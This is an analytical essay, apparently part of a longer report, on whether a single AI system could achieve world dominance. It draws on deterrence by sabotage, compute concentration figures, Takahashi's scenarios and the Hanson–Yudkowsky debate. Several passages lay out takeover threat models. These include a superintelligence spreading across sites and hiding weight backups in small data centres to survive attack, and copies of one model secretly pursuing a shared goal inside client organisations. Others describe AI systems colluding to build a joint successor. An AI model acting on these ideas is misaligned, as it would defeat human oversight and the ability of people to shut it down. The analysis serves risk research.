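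Another objection concerns incentives. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. A small calculation makes the point clearer. Let *V* be the value of success, *C* the cost of the project, *s* the chance of sabotage and *P* any further punishment. Trying is worthwhile if

(1 − *s*) × *V* > *C* + *s* × *P*

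If success is worth 20 times the cost of trying, a 90% chance of sabotage isn't enough to deter a state unless it also expects a punishment worth at least 1.1 times that cost. A state might value success far more if it expected to rule the world, or feared that someone else would.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that tries to build superintelligence anyway. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would justify stronger measures. This is reasonable, but the deterrence then comes partly from the threat of a wider conflict. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became so hard to sabotage that states could threaten only missile strikes, the situation would be dangerously unstable.

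States have sabotaged weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear research and cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. It says a system of mutual threats would be stable only if each side could observe and sabotage the other well enough. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, so sabotage doesn't reliably stop a determined state. The attacks of 2026 add little evidence, because Iran and Ukraine struck during wars that had already begun and weren't trying to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

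Deterrence may fail completely against an AI that no human controls. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that sanctions and legal penalties would mean little to such an AI, and that even military force might lose its effect once the AI could copy itself and secure its own computing and energy. Until then, the AI would depend on data centres and the people who maintain them, so it could have reasons to avoid an attack even if it did not care about punishment.

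Some researchers would rather make AI systems harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win a race or slow one down. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint. These proposals conflict with MAIM on one point, because a project that can survive sabotage is harder to deter. Resilience makes the world safer if the main danger is a surprise attack, but if the main danger is one state getting far ahead, resilience could protect the leader until it was too late for others to respond.

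### One site or many

A superintelligence could also protect itself by spreading across multiple sites. How well this works depends on how many of them must survive for it to keep running. Suppose an enemy attacks every site and has an independent 30% chance of destroying each one.

| System | Chance that it keeps running |
|---|---|
| One site | 70% |
| Ten sites, all needed | 3% |
| Ten sites, any five needed | 95% |
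| Ten sites, any one needed | 99.999% |

Dividing a system among several sites makes it much easier to stop if every site has to take part in every step. Decoupled DiLoCo avoids this weakness in training, and independent copies of a finished model don't have it.

The table overstates the sites' independence. Bahrain's availability zones were separate buildings, but all were within range of the same drones. To avoid this, the owner would have to place the sites in different countries, which would give other governments a say in what happens to the sites.

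Distance between sites also makes the system slower to act as a whole. The table compares three ways to divide a system's capacity equally among sites.

| Arrangement | Time for a joint decision | Capacity left after losing one site |
|---|---|---|
| One campus | microseconds | none |
| Five sites, 1,000 km apart | about 10 milliseconds | 80% |
| Fifty sites on several continents | 100 to 200 milliseconds | 98% |

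These delays matter little for most plans as long as the links work. In 2022 Ukraine moved government data to foreign cloud services to protect it from Russian missiles. Atlantic Council (2026) observes that this left the country totally dependent on network connections that Russia could attack. In October 2026 Iran's security chief threatened undersea cables in the Gulf as well as data centres. An enemy could therefore divide a distributed superintelligence without destroying any of its computers, and the isolated parts would have to stop or follow their standing instructions.

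Adding sites also gives thieves more places to steal the weights from. If each site had a 1% chance of a successful theft in a year, one site would probably stay secure for decades, but with fifty sites the chance of at least one theft would be 39% a year. A theft could give a rival an equally capable model, though it wouldn't weaken the original system directly. Guards and air defences also cost less for one campus than for fifty.

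The owner could avoid some of these problems by running most of the work at a few large, well-defended campuses and keeping spare copies of the weights at many small sites. Even a 72-trillion-weight model would fit in racks drawing about 11 megawatts, and a site of that size would be hard to pick out among the more than ten thousand data centres worldwide. After an attack on the large campuses, a small site would still have the model and could restart some of its work, but it couldn't replace the lost computing power.

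The backup copies would need strict rules about when to take over, or one that lost contact with a working centre might start acting as a second centre. Requiring a majority vote, as Paxos does, prevents this, but an enemy could then stop all central decisions by destroying or isolating at least half of the voting sites.

Spreading data centres out protects the sites much more than it protects the supply chain. Fifty data centres on several continents would still depend on the same few chip factories. A superintelligence could reduce this dependence by building its own factories in several countries, but each would need lithography machines, trained staff or capable robots, and years of work before it produced enough chips to replace those that failed.

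## What the constraints imply for dominance by one system

Dominance is relative, and the limits on a leading AI system also apply to its rivals. A limit therefore makes dominance less likely only if it slows the leader more than the others or gives the others time to catch up.

### Takahashi's four scenarios

Takahashi, whose paper first appeared in Japanese in 2018, connects these limits to four long-term outcomes.

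| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Upper bound | Machines stay below human level and never learn to work without instructions |
| Ecosystem | Many autonomous systems depend on one another, and improvement stops before any of them could dominate |
| Multipolar | One system could come to dominate, but treaties, politics or rivalry prevent it |
| Singleton | One system improves itself until it has a decisive strategic advantage |

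People could not switch off an AI ecosystem, for the same reason they can't switch off the internet or the power grid. An ecosystem of superintelligences would look much like a multipolar world, except that in a multipolar world one actor might still come to dominate.

Takahashi defines a decisive strategic advantage more strictly than Bostrom does. The leader must have an effective answer to every move its opponents could make. Six constraints stand in the way:

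1. *Autonomy.* The system must cope with unexpected situations by itself. Brains manage this, so physics allows it, but nobody knows what it would cost to build.
2. *Self-improvement.* The system must be able to design a better version of itself without extra computing power. This is far easier if its design consists of separate modules. Ten modules with ten options each have ten billion combinations, but only 100 options to test if the system can improve each module separately.
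3. *Energy efficiency.* Erasing information costs energy, which limits ordinary computers.
4. *New hardware.* Once its software is well optimised, the system needs better components. Testing a new physical effect takes as long as the effect itself takes, and a detailed simulation is usually slower still.
5. *Relative advantage.* The system must predict what its rivals will do before they can do it.
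6. *Locality.* Distant computers can't contribute to a fast response, so extra copies stop helping beyond some point.

The scenarios depend first on autonomy. If people can build neither an autonomous machine nor one that redesigns itself until it is autonomous, the result is the upper-bound scenario. A singleton has to overcome or avoid all six constraints, and Takahashi sees two ways to do it. In an *outward* intelligence explosion, the system takes control of most of the world's computing power, despite the constraints on relative advantage and locality. In an *inward* one, it keeps improving its own hardware so that a small initial lead grows exponentially. An ecosystem follows if neither explosion is possible. If at least one is possible, designers' ability to limit the systems' tendency to acquire resources may determine whether the result is a multipolar world or a singleton.

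Takahashi starts by assuming that inventions spread to everyone after a certain time and that temporary imbalances of power even out. Both assumptions favour a world with many powers. People who expect a singleton deny these assumptions, so the analysis can't refute their view.

Takahashi also seems to overrate locality, calling the speed of light a much more stringent limit than energy. On Earth, signal delays are too short to matter in most contests for power. The need for new hardware is a more serious obstacle, because chip factories and data centres take years to build.

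### Whether dominance needs exponentially more computing power

Takahashi's central argument is that more computing power generally brings only logarithmic benefits for prediction, because the computation that many problems require grows polynomially or exponentially with their size. If so, a leader would need an overwhelming advantage to be safe from its rivals.

This is correct for exponential problems but wrong for polynomial ones. If every move in a contest has ten possible replies, looking one move further ahead takes ten times as much computation. If the computation instead grows as the cube of a problem's size, a thousand times the computing power can handle a problem ten times as large.

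| Computing power | Extra moves seen, ten replies per move | Size of problem solved, cubic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 2.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 3 | 10 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 6 | 100 times |

Even a logarithmic gain in foresight can decide a contest. By an old rule of thumb, doubling a chess program's speed adds about 60 rating points, although the strongest programs gain less because most of their games are draws. A 60-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 58.5%, or odds of 1.41 to 1. Each further doubling multiplies the odds by 1.41 again, so

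odds of winning ≈ √(ratio of computing power)

A program with a hundred times its opponent's computing power would win about ten games for every one it lost.

How large an advantage the leader needs then depends on what counts as winning. Suppose a conflict consists of 100 separate engagements and the side that wins more of them prevails. By this rule, a leader with only twice its rival's computing power would have about a 95% chance of prevailing. If instead the rival makes 100 attacks, any one of which would be fatal if it succeeded, a leader with a thousand times the computing power would have a 97% chance of stopping each attack but only a 4% chance of stopping them all. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, it would need about 900,000 times the rival's computing power.

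Takahashi's conclusion therefore follows from the strict definition of decisive advantage. It applies to rivals who can do fatal damage with one successful attack, such as a nuclear strike. But a leader could avoid the problem by disarming them early. If the leader had to stop three attacks instead of 100, the thousandfold advantage would be enough 91% of the time.

Chess is only a rough guide, since both players see the whole board and start with equal forces. Takahashi similarly assumes that rivals control roughly equal amounts of energy and material. A leader with far more factories and weapons could win even if it predicted no better than its opponents.

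### When a chance lead becomes permanent

Takahashi allows one exception. A system might gain a temporary lead by luck and turn it into a decisive advantage before the others caught up. Takahashi calls this a "frozen accident", a phrase Francis Crick used for the idea that the genetic code arose partly by chance and then became fixed because changing it would do too much harm.

The exception depends on how long rivals take to catch up and how long the leader takes to make its position permanent. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) provides some evidence on the first, reporting that open-weight models, which anyone can download, had been four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. A leader could not build a new data centre in four months, let alone a chip factory, so it would need a faster method, such as breaking into its rivals' computers and sabotaging their training runs.

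Rivals may take longer to catch up in the skills needed for dominance. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026. But a rival can defend itself with a model slightly worse than the attacker's, and it has the advantage of controlling its own machines. Measures that protect laboratories against a hostile AI also make it harder for a well-behaved one to stop dangerous competitors.

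### The case for one dominant system

Bostrom argues that whether one system dominates depends mainly on how long an AI takes to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If it takes hours, days or weeks, one project will almost certainly finish the transition before the next begins it. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it together. If it takes months, either could happen. In past technology races, the leader was usually ahead by a few months to a few years. The United States launched its first satellite less than four months after Sputnik, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the first American test.

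Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, rely more on the size of the possible advantage. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. They argue that even if imitating one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in sequence, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. It could also copy itself and share experiences between copies. They add that small advantages can compound very quickly, and cite the Spanish conquistadors, who turned a modest technological lead into dominance.

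The speed estimate concerns what physics allows and compares machines with people, so it does not show that one AI would have an advantage over another that uses the same chips. In the Spanish example, Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital with tens of thousands of indigenous allies, after smallpox had killed much of the city's population. This is better evidence that a small, capable group can dominate by leading a coalition than that it can do so alone.

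*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes how a lead might grow. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses hundreds of thousands of copies of its model to speed up its research. In one ending, its AI makes a deal with a Chinese rival that is a couple of months behind, and their joint successor takes over the world. In the other, the US government transfers other companies' computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%.

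None of these arguments requires a single giant machine. Bostrom's argument depends on one project finishing well ahead of the next, Yudkowsky and Soares's depends on a system being much more capable than its opponents, and OpenBrain's workforce consists of separate copies. Evidence that one machine can't be arbitrarily large and fast therefore does little to weaken them.

### The case against

In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that abilities improve through many small innovations, most of which come from outside any one organisation, so projects that trade and copy them should outpace a project that works alone. He expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, perhaps doubling within weeks or months, but thought the growth would be spread widely, as it was after the invention of farming and industry.

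The computing power of today's companies illustrates Hanson's point. A company with 12% of the world's AI computing power would have to use it more than seven times as productively as everyone else to match their combined research.

Yudkowsky replied that human brains differ little from chimpanzee brains in basic design, but the difference was enough for people to dominate the planet. He added that an AI could improve the process by which it improves, which no earlier technology could do, and that it would have no reason to share its discoveries.

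Later events partly support each of them. Several companies have built similar models within months of one another, at enormous cost, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to a breakthrough by one small team. But these models learned their broad abilities through a few general methods, whereas Hanson had been sympathetic to projects that built up large stores of specific knowledge. Neither result shows what will happen once AI does most AI research.

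In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler questioned whether a superintelligence has to be an agent. He described *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that each do a limited task, such as designing a circuit or testing a drug. Some services would develop new ones, so AI could improve itself without any one system having long-term plans. People could then get superhuman help with any task without building an agent that might try to rule them.

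The market has only partly followed Drexler's description. Companies sell general models instead of thousands of specialised ones, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports explosive growth in demand for models that work as agents. Most copies of these models still do limited tasks for particular customers, as Drexler's services would. But his argument is about whether there has to be a single agent, and it leaves open who owns the services. If one company or government owned and directed the best services, they would all work towards its plans, even if they had no shared plan of their own.

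### How much a three-month lead is worth

A lead in time has to become a lead in capability before it can produce dominance. The size of the capability lead depends on how quickly the leader improves and whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder.

Bostrom expresses the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system, and *recalcitrance* is how strongly the system resists improvement. Suppose that an AI does all the work on itself, so that optimisation power is proportional to its capability *C*. If recalcitrance stays constant, *C* grows exponentially. More generally,

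d*C*/d*t* = *k* × *C*^*p*

where *k* sets the pace. If *p* is 1, capability doubles at regular intervals. If *p* is below 1, improvement has diminishing returns and each doubling takes longer than the last. If *p* is above 1, each doubling takes less time.

Consider a leader whose closest rival follows exactly the same path three months later. With constant returns, the leader is ahead by a factor of

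2^(lead / doubling time)

A three-month lead makes the leader about 91 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every two weeks (6.5 doublings), but only 1.4 times as capable if it doubles every six months (half a doubling). The table also shows diminishing returns (*p* = 0.5), starting at the two-week pace, and increasing returns (*p* = 1.5), starting at the six-month pace.

| Months since the leader started | Two weeks, constant | Six months, constant | Two weeks at first, diminishing | Six months at first, increasing |
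|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91 | 1.4 | 11 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 91 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 91 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

With constant returns, the ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's stays the same for as long as both systems keep improving. A leader that is 91 times as capable can use that advantage at any time, whereas a leader with diminishing returns has to act in the first few months.

If capability works like computing power in chess, a 91-fold lead gives the leader about a 90% chance of winning each engagement, and a 1.4-fold lead gives it a 54% chance. A leader in the six-month case would be slightly better than its rival at most things but would have no obvious way to subdue it.

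Hardware growth is much closer to the six-month case. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, doubling every six months. A two-week doubling time would have to come almost entirely from software. It would also need improvements that don't involve training a new model from scratch, because a full training run often takes longer than two weeks.

Evidence from research in other fields suggests diminishing returns to research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that keeping chips on their usual path of improvement took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Similarly, each equal reduction in a language model's error requires multiplying the computation. AI research could still speed up if AI systems multiplied the research effort faster than the problems became harder. At the current pace, a three-month lead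 is therefore weak grounds for expecting dominance, but it could be decisive if AI research became many times faster.

### Coalitions against the leader

A leader must also be able to beat its rivals combined. Two rivals working together are stronger than a leader that is 1.4 times as capable as each of them. If the leader is 91 times as capable as each rival, even 50 of them would fall well short, and they would lose part of their strength to coordination.

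States have often joined forces against whichever one seemed likely to dominate. England, the Dutch Republic and Austria fought France together from 1702 to 1713, and a large European coalition defeated Napoleon a century later. Similarly, when one species becomes very common, its specialised predators and parasites thrive, which usually stops it from displacing all the others.

Coalitions can fail. In the third century BC the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals in China, although they had formed several alliances against it. Qin made separate deals with individual members and then defeated them one at a time. A leading AI could try the same, for example by offering one rival access to its model. The rivals must also recognise the danger early enough, which is harder if the leader keeps its best system secret. If they do, they may threaten sabotage before the leader is strong enough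 to resist.

### How concentrated computing power is now

No single site comes close to holding most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 first in both computing capacity, equal to 1.475 million H100s, and power, at 1,246 megawatts. The 99 sites that Epoch tracks have 15.7 gigawatts in total. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that in early December 2026 these sites had 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. If their share of power is similar, the world total is about 34 gigawatts and Colossus 2 has 3.7% of it. Given the 90% range, its share could be anywhere from about 2% to 6%.

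The largest site had roughly the same share a year earlier. In December 2025, New Carlisle had the equivalent of 470,000 H100s, about 3% of the 16 million that Epoch estimates were running worldwide. Since then, record capacity at a single site has grown only slightly faster than the world's total.

No company has owned the largest AI data centre for long. In Epoch AI's list of the largest sites by date, first place changed six times between June 2025 and May 2026, among sites owned by Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If owning the largest site gave a company a compounding advantage, first place should have changed less often.

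Ownership of AI computing power is much more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google is the largest owner, with about a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

The companies that develop the leading models often don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five of them used in December 2025. The last column compares its median estimates with the 16 million H100-equivalents then running.

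| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

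OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is so small that the order could be wrong. A coalition of the other four developers would have had two and a half times as much computing power as OpenAI. The world total is also uncertain. If new chips take six months rather than three to come into use, only about 12 million H100-equivalents were running, and each developer's share would be a third higher.

These shares are rising. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's running AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch calculates that if two companies with a combined 20% share quadrupled their computing power every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch calls this a naive illustration and notes that such growth would soon require spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year. Even if it happened, the 80% would be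 split between two competing companies.

Developers also depend on data centre owners that may be their rivals. Anthropic rents from Google, and in 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI for up to $15 billion a year. An owner could refuse to renew such a contract or, in an emergency, cut off the power. A developer whose AI was about to dominate the world might therefore first have to win over or overpower the owners of the data centres it uses.

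AI computing power is most concentrated at the level of countries. The United States has received 72% of it since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the US government took control of its companies' data centres, it could have more than half of the world's AI computing power without building anything. This makes the second ending of *AI 2027* easier to imagine than one company reaching the same share by itself.

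The leading developer is probably less than four months ahead of its closest competitor, because the best open-weight models are four months behind the best closed ones, and several closed developers have models better than any open-weight one. But this comparison covers only released models. A developer could be further ahead with a model that it uses internally, and a self-improving system would first appear among such internal models.

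### Site, model and agency

The physical limits do most to weaken the idea that one site could dominate. The largest site, with 3.7% of the world's computing power, would need software about 26 times as efficient as everyone else's to match all the others combined. Its owner would also have little reason to rely on it alone, since several sites are harder to destroy than one.

A single dominant model is easier to imagine than a single centralised system, because it doesn't have to fit in one place. Flaws shared by all its copies would make it fragile, but nothing in the physics or the economics prevents one model from doing most of the world's work.

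Dominance by one system requires its parts to act as a single agent, and the constraints limit this kind of unity least. Distant parts can still agree quickly enough to follow one plan. It is harder to keep the same goals through many updates and to replace a centre that has gone wrong, and better hardware does not solve either problem.

A set of copies could therefore dominate without a central machine if they shared a goal and could settle disputes. They might not need to run on their owner's hardware. If most governments and companies used copies of one model, and those copies secretly worked towards a common end, they would already be inside the organisations they were trying to control. This scenario is demanding because the copies would have to recognise and rely on one another while working for rival customers, who could notice and switch them off.

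Several systems could dominate as a coalition, and they might prefer this to fighting. Suppose one AI has a 60% chance of winning a war against another, and the war would destroy 30% of everything they value. The stronger side can expect 42% of the original total from fighting, and the weaker side 28%. If they instead build a joint successor that gives their goals weights of 60% and 40%, both do better. People rarely manage agreements like this because neither side can be sure the other will keep its promises. AI systems might be able to build the successor together, but each would need a reliable way to verify the successor's goals.

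A coalition like this would count as a singleton in Bostrom's sense once all its members were bound by the same highest-level decisions. Until then the outcome would be multipolar, because any member could leave and side with outsiders. A close race favours a coalition over a single winner, because a leader only 1.4 times as capable as its rivals gains more from having allies than from fighting every rival.
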